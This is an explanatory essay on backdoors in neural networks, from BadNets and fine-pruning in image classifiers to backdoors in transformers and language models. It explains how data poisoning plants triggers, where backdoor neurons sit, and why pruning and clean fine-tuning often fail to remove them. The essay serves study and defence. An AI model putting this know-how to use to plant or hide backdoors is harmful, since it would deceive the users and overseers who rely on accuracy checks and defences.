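# Dormant neurons and the localization of backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

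## Backdoors, neurons and what it means to locate a behavior

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained or written into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a street-sign classifier that labels stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carry a certain sticker. A self-driving car relying on that classifier might drive through an intersection without stopping.

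How hard a backdoor is to remove depends on where in the network it sits. A defender can safely cut it out if it sits in a few neurons that do nothing on ordinary inputs, but if it runs through neurons the network also needs for those inputs, cutting them damages the classifier too. Early evidence pointed to the easier case. Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to the trigger, and a year later Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defense around removing such neurons. Large language models have a different architecture, and it is much less clear that their backdoors are separate from the parts that handle ordinary inputs.

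### What the user can check

Backdoors are a practical worry because training a large network is expensive and many people leave it to someone else. Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends training data and a network design to an outside company and gets back a trained model, or who downloads a finished model and adapts it. The user tests the model on labeled examples they held back and accepts it if it gets enough of them right. These examples are all clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass as easily as one without a backdoor.

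The attacker typically plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that contain the trigger and have wrong labels. The trigger detector has to go into the weights of the network that the user specified, because the user has fixed the design and would notice a small extra network that detects the sticker and overrides the main one. Training could put the detector in a separate part of the network or mix it in with everything else.

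Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, Liu and colleagues count how often triggered inputs get it. If any wrong answer will do, they use 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs), so a classifier that gets 85% of clean signs and 17% of triggered signs right would have an ASR of 80%. The user can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, because that requires the trigger, so they have to decide what to remove, and when to stop, from clean data alone.

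### Neurons, channels, pruning and fine-tuning

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a simple function to produce its activation. The image and speech classifiers in the early backdoor work mostly use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron can be completely off. Liu and colleagues define a neuron as dormant on an input if its activation is exactly zero, but their defense ranks neurons by average activation over many clean inputs. In that looser sense, a dormant neuron is one whose activation is zero, or close to zero on average, over clean inputs. A backdoor neuron is one that the backdoor depends on, whether or not it is dormant.

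Image classifiers are usually convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The outputs of one filter form a channel, which is roughly a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. All the neurons in a channel share one filter, so when Liu and colleagues write about pruning a neuron in a convolutional layer, they mean removing the whole channel. Pruning is the permanent removal of a neuron, a channel or, in language models, an attention head, usually by setting its weights or output to zero. Engineers were already pruning networks to reduce the computation needed to run them.

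Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and each weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here the learning rate η controls the size of the step, and training repeats the step over many batches of examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from the weights of an already trained network, with a smaller learning rate and usually much less data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, a convolutional network, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. Users who lack the resources to train a model can therefore often still fine-tune one.

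### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. In each layer, attention heads working in parallel first add information from other positions to this total. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of neurons much like those described above, then processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), writes the residual stream after layer ℓ as h_ℓ =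 h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), where h_0 is the embedding and the sum runs over layers 1 to ℓ. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one head's or MLP's contribution and let the rest of the network run, though everything downstream then computes from a changed total.

### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation disables a component during a run to measure which behavior depends on it, usually by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Pruning, by contrast, removes a component permanently as a repair. In ablation, the choice between zero and the average can matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that it did more damage than zero in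 their image classifiers. The choice makes little difference for a neuron that is dormant on clean inputs, because its average on those inputs is about zero.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another. To study a backdoor, a researcher can save the activation from a run with the trigger, paste it into a run without the trigger, and compute how much of the backdoor comes back:

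recovery = (M_patched − M_clean) ÷ (M_triggered − M_clean)

M is some measure of the backdoor's output, such as the logit of the attacker's chosen answer. A recovery near 1 means this component is enough to cause the behavior. Pasting in the other direction, from the clean run into the triggered one, tests whether the behavior needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests often give different results.

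A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether it contains the trigger. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this is because the researcher trains the probe separately, without using the model's own predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units that hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. Only the unit holding i + j + k affects the output. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, even though deleting that unit doesn't change the output.

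Real models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what drives the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Ablating internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image transformers that count objects, where some middle-layer activations drove the count even though a probe could recover it from them only weakly. A probe can still be useful for detecting a backdoor, even though it does not identify which parts of the model produce the behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a backdoored language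 model. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

### Three things "localized" can mean

A researcher who claims to have localized a backdoor may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

A component is selective if it responds to triggered inputs and not to clean ones. Recording activations is enough to show this. A backdoor is causally concentrated if it stops working when a small set of components is disabled. Showing this requires ablating those components and measuring ASR before and after. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score that, for a backdoor, equals 1 − (ASR after ÷ ASR before). A backdoor is separable if a defender can remove it without harming clean behavior, so showing separability also requires measuring clean accuracy. Separability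 is relative to a method, since retraining from scratch on clean data would remove any backdoor. In the example below, the method is pruning.

Three hypothetical sign classifiers, called Spread, Shared and Separate, are tested on equal numbers of stop signs and speed-limit signs. In its last step, each classifier adds up the activations of certain neurons and answers "speed limit" if the total is above 50 and "stop" otherwise. The trigger is a sticker on a stop sign.

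| Classifier | Neurons | Clean stop sign | Clean speed-limit sign | Stop sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100 sign neurons, each | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 sticker neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 neuron | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate | 1 sign neuron | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Separate | 1 sticker neuron | 0 | 0 | 100 |

All three have a clean accuracy of 100% and an ASR of 100%, so the user's accuracy check cannot tell them apart.

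A component can be selective without the backdoor being causally concentrated. Spread contains a perfectly selective neuron, and a probe on that neuron would detect the sticker every time. But the neuron supplies only 1 of the 101 points, and pruning it leaves the ASR at 100%. The defender would have to prune 51 of the 101 neurons to get a stickered stop sign back down to 50 points, and by then the classifier would also misclassify speed-limit signs as stop signs.

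In Shared, the backdoor is concentrated in a single neuron, and pruning that neuron brings the ASR to zero. Clean accuracy also falls to 50%, because the same neuron recognizes speed-limit signs, so the backdoor is not separable by pruning. Separate is the only case where the backdoor is both concentrated and separable, since pruning the sticker neuron brings the ASR to zero and leaves clean accuracy at 100%.

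Separability also explains why dormant neurons are an attractive target. If every neuron in a set outputs exactly zero on all clean inputs, removing the set cannot change any clean output, so a backdoor concentrated in those neurons is separable. The guarantee weakens if "dormant" means only close to zero on average, because a neuron that is inactive on 99 clean images and strongly active on the hundredth may be the one that detects a rare sign.

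There is some evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance in practice, as it is in Spread. Morcos and colleagues scored neurons and channels in ordinary image classifiers by how strongly they favored one class of image, then ablated them. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits, and it was negative, at −0.428, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These results concern selectivity for image classes, not for triggers. The wider evidence is mixed, so selectivity is a good reason to test a neuron but cannot replace the test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), for example, cites work in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones.

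The test can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose Separate had two identical sticker neurons. Pruning either one would leave a total of 100 and an ASR of 100%, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Patching would suggest that each one matters, since pasting either neuron's triggered activation into a clean run is enough to change the classification from stop sign to speed limit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model, this can happen with any number of components from two upward. Heimersheim and Nanda describe something similar in transformers, where backup heads start doing a task when the head that normally does it is ablated. They cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If no single ablation stops a backdoor, the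 backdoor may be spread across many components, or it may have a backup.

Other methods may still work when pruning fails. If the sticker reaches the neuron in Shared through a separate incoming weight, setting that weight to zero removes the backdoor without changing how the network classifies speed-limit signs. However, the weight is hard to find without a stickered sign to test on. In language models, a neuron that carries a backdoor may well serve other functions too, as in Shared, because individual neurons are often polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection.

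## 2017: BadNets finds neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues set out in *BadNets* to demonstrate an attack, and they looked inside the finished networks mainly to understand why it worked.

### Fitting two networks into one

Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that merges their outputs. But the user has fixed the architecture, so a single network of the ordinary size has to do all of this.

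BadNets used training to find suitable weights for the backdoor. It added copies of a random share of the training images, with the trigger and the attacker's label, and trained the network on the enlarged set. Some attacks also required changing the learning rate or the number of examples per training step to bring the training error down. Because the loss depends only on the final answers, training rather than the attacker determines where the trigger detector goes and whether it is confined to a few neurons.

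### Handwritten digits: a detector in the first layer

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Without a backdoor, the network misclassified 0.5% of the digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

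BadNets first tests attacks that make the network read one particular digit as another whenever the bright pixel is present, covering all 90 pairs. The attack failed most often when a 1 was supposed to be read as a 5, but even then only 0.09% of triggered images didn't get the attacker's label. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor. In a broader attack, the trigger made the network read every digit i as i + 1. Average error was 0.48% on clean images and 0.56% on triggered ones, counting the attacker's label as correct. The attack already worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

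The i + 1 attack needs more than a trigger detector, because the wrong answer also depends on the digit. Gu and colleagues' idealized version has two complete digit classifiers, one with shifted labels, and a third network that switches between them. A single small network presumably uses the same digit features for both sets of labels, so part of the backdoor would be shared with normal classification. If the detector is separate, a defender could still stop the attack by disabling it.

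Gu and colleagues then plotted the first-layer filters of two networks with the i + 1 backdoor, one for each trigger. Both networks had filters that appeared dedicated to the trigger, and Gu and colleagues inferred that deeper layers would represent its presence in only a few neurons. This is weak evidence by itself, because they judged the filters by appearance and reported no test in which they disabled one and measured the ASR.

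### Traffic signs: a detector in the last convolutional layer

The second experiment was closer to a real application. It used a Faster R-CNN to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. In this network, five convolutional layers extract features from the photograph, another part proposes regions that may contain a sign, and fully connected layers classify each region. The dataset contained 8,612 images of US signs. Gu and colleagues used three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign.

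When they trained the network to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, it did so 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. But in the network trained with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

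Another version of the attack gave each triggered sign a random wrong label. With the yellow square, the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honest network. Clean accuracy was 86.4%, so the ASR for an attack with no particular target was about 98.5%.

This time Gu and colleagues found no filters that looked dedicated to the trigger, but they did find dedicated neurons in the last convolutional layer. For a network with the random-label backdoor, they averaged this layer's activations over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted one map from the other. Three distinct groups of neurons stood out. Gu and colleagues say that these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present, and that the trigger does not affect the others. Averages can't establish this, because a neuron that fires on a few rare clean images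 may not show up in them.

They believe the difference from the digit network is partly due to how the trigger varies. In the digit images, the trigger is the same pixels in the same place every time, so one small filter can match it. Traffic signs appear at many sizes and angles, and they argue that the stickers do too. Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to edges and patches of color, which later layers combine into more complex shapes, and the network may build up its sticker detector in the same gradual way. In their own set-up, however, the stickers varied in size but not in angle, because they scaled each pasted sticker to the sign but could not tilt it to match. They also did not test the explanation, for instance by varying the size of the trigger in the digit images. The two networks differ in other ways that might matter, including depth. In the 2019 journal version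 of the paper, Gu and colleagues kept the remark about scale and angle but dropped the account of gradual build-up.

Whether a backdoor is localized can depend on the layer, as the sign network shows. A researcher who had examined only its early filters would have concluded that its backdoor wasn't localized.

### Swedish signs and the amplification test

Gu and colleagues next asked whether the backdoor would survive if a user adapted the US network to Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, replaced the fully connected layers with new ones for five Swedish sign classes, and trained the new layers on clean Swedish images. This removed the link from the sticker neurons to any particular wrong answer, but the neurons remained and still fired when a Swedish sign carried the sticker.

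The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones, a gap of 13.3 points. Part of that gap arises because a sticker makes a sign harder to read, even without a backdoor. A Swedish network built from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones, which leaves about 11 points for the backdoor on average. The effect varies widely by class. On warning signs, the network without the backdoor lost 17.3 points to the sticker and the backdoored one lost 22.6, so most of that loss would have occurred without the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the losses were 4.8 and 22.3 points.

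In the experiment that matters most for localization, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the three groups of neurons by a factor k to make the neurons fire more strongly. They repeated the adaptation to Swedish signs for each value of k.

| k | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered signs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
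| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The activation maps show only that certain neurons fire when the sticker is present, which is also when the network makes mistakes. The sticker could cause both, with the neurons contributing almost nothing to the mistakes, like the sticker neuron in the hypothetical classifier Spread. In the amplification test, the researchers keep the images the same and change only the neurons. Raising k from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy by 16.5 points on triggered signs and 6.6 on clean ones. The new fully connected layers also differ between values of k, because each network was retrained separately, but chance differences in training are unlikely to produce such a steady trend. The neurons therefore do affect the output, and they affect it more when the sticker is present.

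This falls short of showing that the backdoor depends on them. The test measured what happens when the neurons are turned up, in a network with new final layers, and it counted errors of any kind. It did not measure whether the original US backdoor would stop working without them. Setting k to zero would have come close to testing that, because it would have cut these neurons off from the image, but Gu and colleagues used only values from 1 to 100. In the terms of the previous section, they showed that the neurons are selective and have some causal influence, but not that the backdoor is causally concentrated in them or that it is separable.

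The fall in clean accuracy is a warning about separability. The 2019 version specifies that Gu and colleagues multiplied the biases of these neurons as well as their input weights. For a ReLU neuron with weighted input w·x and bias b, this gives

ReLU(k(w·x + b)) = k · ReLU(w·x + b)

for any positive k. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero stays at zero however large k becomes. If all these neurons had been completely silent on clean Swedish signs, amplifying them should have left clean accuracy roughly where it was. Instead it fell by 15.5 points between k = 1 and k = 100. The likely explanation is that some of the neurons were slightly active on clean signs. An activation of 0.1 may be harmless, but at k = 100 it becomes 10. The 2017 version mentions only the weights, and in that case there is a second possibility. A neuron with w·x = 1 and b = −3 is silent at first, but at k = 10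 its sum is 7 and it fires. On either reading, clean signs could reach these neurons. They may have been quieter on the US signs that the network originally learned from.

Near the end of the 2017 BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues suggested that a defender might look for and inspect parts of a network that never activate during validation. In their 2018 fine-pruning paper, Liu and colleagues went further and pruned such parts.

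### Spare capacity

Liu and colleagues also argue that if a network can learn to misbehave on triggered inputs without getting worse on clean ones, it must have had spare learning capacity for the backdoor to use. They credit *BadNets* with this observation. They found that the result also held beyond traffic signs, in a face recognizer triggered by a pair of sunglasses and a speech recognizer triggered by a noise pattern. Both networks had neurons in the last convolutional layer that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones.

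Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned the idea into mathematics for problems with two classes. A small example shows how it works. Suppose each input has two features, x and y, and the correct label is the sign of x. In clean data x lies between −5 and 5, and y is always 0. The classifier

sign(x + 10y)

gets every clean input right, because the second term vanishes. If the trigger sets y to 1, the sum is always positive, and the classifier answers "positive" whatever x is. The attacker has used a feature that clean data never touch. Manoj and Blum define a problem's memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a learner could attach arbitrary labels while still classifying real data correctly. They prove that this quantity characterizes how vulnerable the problem is to backdoors. They also prove that if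 a linear classifier has many more dimensions than the data occupy, a trigger chosen at random will work with high probability.

In this example y behaves like a dormant neuron, and removing it removes the backdoor. But a network can have spare capacity without having spare neurons. Suppose it stores the same information in two other features, p = x + y and q = x − y. On clean data both equal x, so a defender who searched for dormant features would find none. The classifier sign(5.5p − 4.5q) is the same function as before, with the same backdoor, because 5.5(x + y) − 4.5(x − y) = x + 10y. The spare capacity now lies along a direction, the difference between p and q, which is zero on clean data.

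Recent work on image classifiers suggests that this distinction matters in practice. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied transformers that process an image as a sequence of patches, including some trained with the *BadNets* trigger. They took pairs of clean and triggered images and averaged the difference in activations at one layer, which gave a single direction r for each model. They then removed that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

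new W = W − r rᵀ W

Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Removing a direction therefore separated these backdoors from the models' clean behavior, but a direction may involve every coordinate of the residual stream a little. For this reason, Karayalçin and colleagues consider searching for individual backdoor neurons less principled in transformers. Their method requires the trigger, so it is a way of studying backdoors and not a defense.

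### Choosing the neurons first

An attacker can also decide in advance where the backdoor will go. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), by a different group from the one behind fine-pruning, describes an attack on a finished network that doesn't require its training data. The attacker picks one or a few internal neurons, computes a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains the later layers so that these neurons lead to the desired answer. The attack worked on networks for tasks including face recognition, speech recognition and simulated driving, and it added an average of 2.35% to the errors on ordinary test data.

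Such a network has a handful of neurons closely tied to the trigger only because the attacker put the backdoor there. The result shows that a few neurons are enough to carry a backdoor, but not that poisoned training data would produce the same arrangement. The same caution applies to *Lazare, veni foras*, in which Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) wrote language-model backdoors into fewer than ten dormant neurons and found that an automated inspection of the weights could often detect the change.

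In one failed attempt, Liu, Ma and colleagues started from an arbitrary trigger, such as a company logo, and searched the network for neurons that responded to it, planning to strengthen the connections from those neurons to the output. Often many neurons responded to the trigger, but none had a strong causal effect. Gu and colleagues did find neurons that responded only to the trigger, but they looked after training their network on thousands of triggered images. Liu, Ma and colleagues searched a network that had not been trained on the trigger at all, so the poisoned training probably created the sticker neurons in *BadNets*.

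## 2018: Pruning inactive neurons, and why fine-tuning leaves them alone

Gu and colleagues found the sticker neurons by comparing activations on clean and triggered images, which a defender can't do without the trigger. Liu and colleagues used only the activations on clean images. If a backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, a defender can find and delete those neurons without knowing what the trigger looks like, or even whether the network has a backdoor.

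### Three backdoored networks

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues rebuilt three attacks from earlier papers.

One network recognizes faces using the DeepID design, which has three convolutional layers followed by two parallel branches that merge near the output. The dataset contains 100 images each of 1,283 people, with a tenth of the images reserved for testing. Liu and colleagues pasted the trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses, onto the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and labeled those images as one target person. The trained network recognized 97.8% of clean faces and had an ASR of 100%, meaning that it identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as the target.

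Another network, an AlexNet with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, recognizes spoken digits from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a recording change over time. The training set had 3,000 clean recordings, 300 for each digit. Liu and colleagues added 300 more that contained a specific noise pattern and were labeled as the next digit up (9 became 0). Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, clean accuracy was 99%, but the ASR was only 77%.

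The traffic-sign network is the Faster R-CNN from *BadNets*. The trigger was a Post-it note, and the attack was meant to make the network output a random wrong label. Liu and colleagues added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the training set was poisoned. The backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 85% and an ASR of 99.2%.

### The pruning procedure

The defender needs the network, some clean validation data and a limit on how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose.

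1. Run the validation data through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Rank these neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Prune the lowest-ranked neuron that remains, and measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat step 3 until clean accuracy has fallen past the limit.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later convolutional layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect. The procedure takes little compute because it involves no training, and anyone with access to the network can run the network on validation data.

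Suppose a layer has ten channels. Six are silent on every image, two have an average activation of 0.1 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and the last two average 4 on both. The first six cuts should change nothing. The next two should remove the backdoor and hardly affect clean accuracy. The ninth removes a channel that clean images need, so accuracy should drop and the defender stops.

Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in all of their networks. They first pruned neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and both clean accuracy and ASR stayed level. Next they pruned neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and ASR fell while clean accuracy held. Finally they pruned neurons that clean inputs activated, and clean accuracy fell too.

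The attack success rate collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer had been pruned, depending on the network. The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 channels, so its backdoor still worked after at least roughly 170 of them were gone. The backdoor neurons were therefore not the least active in the layer, and pruning even the least active half would not have disabled the backdoor. Dormancy on clean inputs is also a poor way to detect a backdoor, because most of the dormant neurons were not part of it.

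ASR may also have collapsed late because several neurons carried the backdoor redundantly, as in the hypothetical classifier with two identical sticker neurons. Some of them could then have been pruned earlier without any visible effect on ASR. The pruning curve cannot rule this out. It also cannot show how small a set of neurons the backdoor depends on, because Liu and colleagues had removed most of the layer by the time ASR fell. One way to find out would be to restore the silent neurons and prune only those that respond to the trigger. The curve does show that pruning could separate these backdoors from clean behavior, since clean accuracy was still close to its original level when ASR collapsed.

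### Where to stop

The defender cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), so they keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers, by which point they have probably already removed the backdoor neurons. Liu and colleagues stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The 35% ASR for traffic signs overstates how much of the backdoor remained, because it includes every wrong answer, even those that any network makes when a sticker obscures a sign. In *BadNets*, the network without a backdoor correctly classified 90.0% of clean signs and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, for an ASR of 1 − 82.0/90.0, or about 9%. Since 35% is well above 9%, pruning seems to have left part of this backdoor working.

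The rule also works only if pruning removes the backdoor neurons before it starts to reduce the network's clean accuracy, and nothing guarantees that order. Liu and colleagues went on to show that an attacker who knows about the defense can reverse it.

### Why a dormant neuron gets no gradient

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean data, which might seem a more natural repair than pruning, leaves the neurons that the backdoor uses unchanged. A neuron that is off for every clean input doesn't affect clean accuracy, so changing its weights would not lower the loss. Gradient descent also cannot change those weights, as a short calculation shows.

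Take a neuron with inputs x, incoming weights w and bias b. Its sum is z = w·x + b and its activation is a = ReLU(z). It adds v·a to some sum s in the next layer, where v is its outgoing weight. Write g for ∂L/∂s, the rate at which the loss changes as s changes. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂v = g · a

∂L/∂w = g · v · ReLU′(z) · x

∂L/∂b = g · v · ReLU′(z)

ReLU′(z) is the slope of the ReLU function, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. On an input where z is negative, a and ReLU′(z) are both zero, so all three gradients are zero whatever g is, even if the network is badly wrong about that input. If z is negative for every clean input, the average gradients over any clean batch are also zero, so training on clean data will not change the weights, however long it runs.

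Researchers already knew that gradient descent does not update a ReLU neuron on inputs that leave it inactive. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, listed this as a possible disadvantage, because a neuron that never activates at the start of training might never learn anything. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) derives a general formula for weight updates and, as a sanity check, shows that it gives the same result.

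For a backdoor, let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the neuron compute ReLU(2t − 1). Suppose the neuron adds 3 times its activation to the score for "speed limit". The table compares a clean stop sign with a correctly labeled stop sign that has the sticker. We assume the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.9 on the stickered sign, which is also the value of g under the usual loss function for classifiers.

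| | Clean sign (t = 0) | Stickered sign, correct label (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 2t − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Activation | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient on the outgoing weight (3) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gradient on the incoming weight (2) | 0 | 2.7 |
| Gradient on the bias (−1) | 0 | 2.7 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the stickered sign changes the weights to 2.991 and 1.973 and the bias to −1.027. The neuron's contribution on triggered signs falls from 3 to about 2.83. A defender could soon remove the backdoor by repeating this step, but would need the trigger to do so. With only clean signs, every step gives the values in the middle column.

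### Weight decay

Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step whether or not its neuron is active:

new w = w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

If the gradient is zero, this reduces to multiplying the weight by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a decay λ of 0.0005, the factor is 0.999995. About 99.5% of the weight remains after 1,000 steps, and halving it would take almost 139,000. If the incoming weight, the bias and the outgoing weight all decay over those 1,000 steps, the example neuron's contribution falls from 3 to 2.97, which is too little to help the defender.

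This calculation is for plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If weight decay is added to the gradient and is its only nonzero term, this division cancels out the term's small size, and the weight moves by about the learning rate η per step. At η = 0.001, 1,000 steps would take the incoming weight from 2 to about 1. With the bias still at −1, the neuron would then barely respond to the trigger. So clean fine-tuning with some optimizers may disable even a completely dormant neuron.

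There is good evidence that inactive ReLU neurons get stuck in practice. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional channels and counted those that became inactive on the whole training set. Many became inactive early in training, and few recovered. They also compared two kinds of noise in small networks trained on handwritten digits. The noise in ordinary gradients, which does not change the weights of inactive neurons, produced about as many dead neurons as normal training. Gaussian noise, which also changes those weights, produced far fewer. This is expected if dead neurons stay dead because updates do not reach them.

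### Fine-tuning on its own

The zero-gradient argument is sound for a neuron that is off on every clean input, but Liu and colleagues report mixed results on whether it describes real backdoors. They fine-tuned each network on clean data until its performance stopped changing, without pruning it first.

| Network | ASR before (%) | ASR after pruning alone (%) | ASR after fine-tuning alone (%) | Clean accuracy before and after fine-tuning (%) |
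|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97.8, 97.8 |
| Speech | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 99.0, 99.0 |
| Traffic sign | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 84.9, 85.7 |

The traffic-sign results largely fit the argument. In the speech network, fine-tuning cut the ASR by more than two-fifths, a large drop for a procedure that supposedly leaves the backdoor neurons unchanged. In the face network, it removed the backdoor completely without lowering clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning does not always work, but they don't discuss why it worked so well on the face network. The explanations below are inferences that no experiment on that network has tested.

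### Nearly silent is not silent

The simplest explanation is that the backdoor neurons in the face network were only nearly dormant. A neuron with a low average activation can still be active on some inputs. In a speech recognizer that Maas and colleagues studied, ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer were active on only 11% of inputs on average, but such a neuron still gets a gradient from one input in nine. The condition for a zero gradient is stricter for a convolutional channel, whose shared filter stays fixed only if the channel is off at every position in every clean image. Liu and colleagues use a weaker form of the argument later in their paper, writing that the gradients of backdoor neurons are close to 0 and that fine-tuning leaves these neurons largely unaffected.

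Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, measured this activity in a very similar network. They used the YouTube face data with the same 1,283 people and a DeepID design, but their trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. In the second-to-last layer, they picked out the 1% of neurons whose activations differed most between clean and triggered images. Their activations averaged 1,172 on triggered images and 137 on clean ones, so these neurons were still active on clean images, but much less so. The five other backdoored networks they tested showed the same pattern.

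Yet clean fine-tuning lowered ASR on this face network only from 97.2% to 95.1%. Some activity on clean inputs is therefore not enough for fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, and neither the face data nor the DeepID design alone can explain the exception in the 2018 results. The two studies also used different triggers and different amounts of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues made only one pass over their fine-tuning data, while Liu and colleagues continued to convergence. Longer training gives small gradients more time to add up, but nobody has varied the trigger and the amount of training separately on this network.

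### Changes elsewhere in the network

Fine-tuning can also disable a backdoor neuron without changing its weights or bias. The example neuron computes ReLU(2t − 1), and in a deep network t would be the output of earlier neurons. Clean inputs activate many of those neurons, so fine-tuning changes their weights. If this reduces t on triggered signs from 1 to 0.4, then 2t − 1 becomes −0.2 and the backdoor neuron no longer fires.

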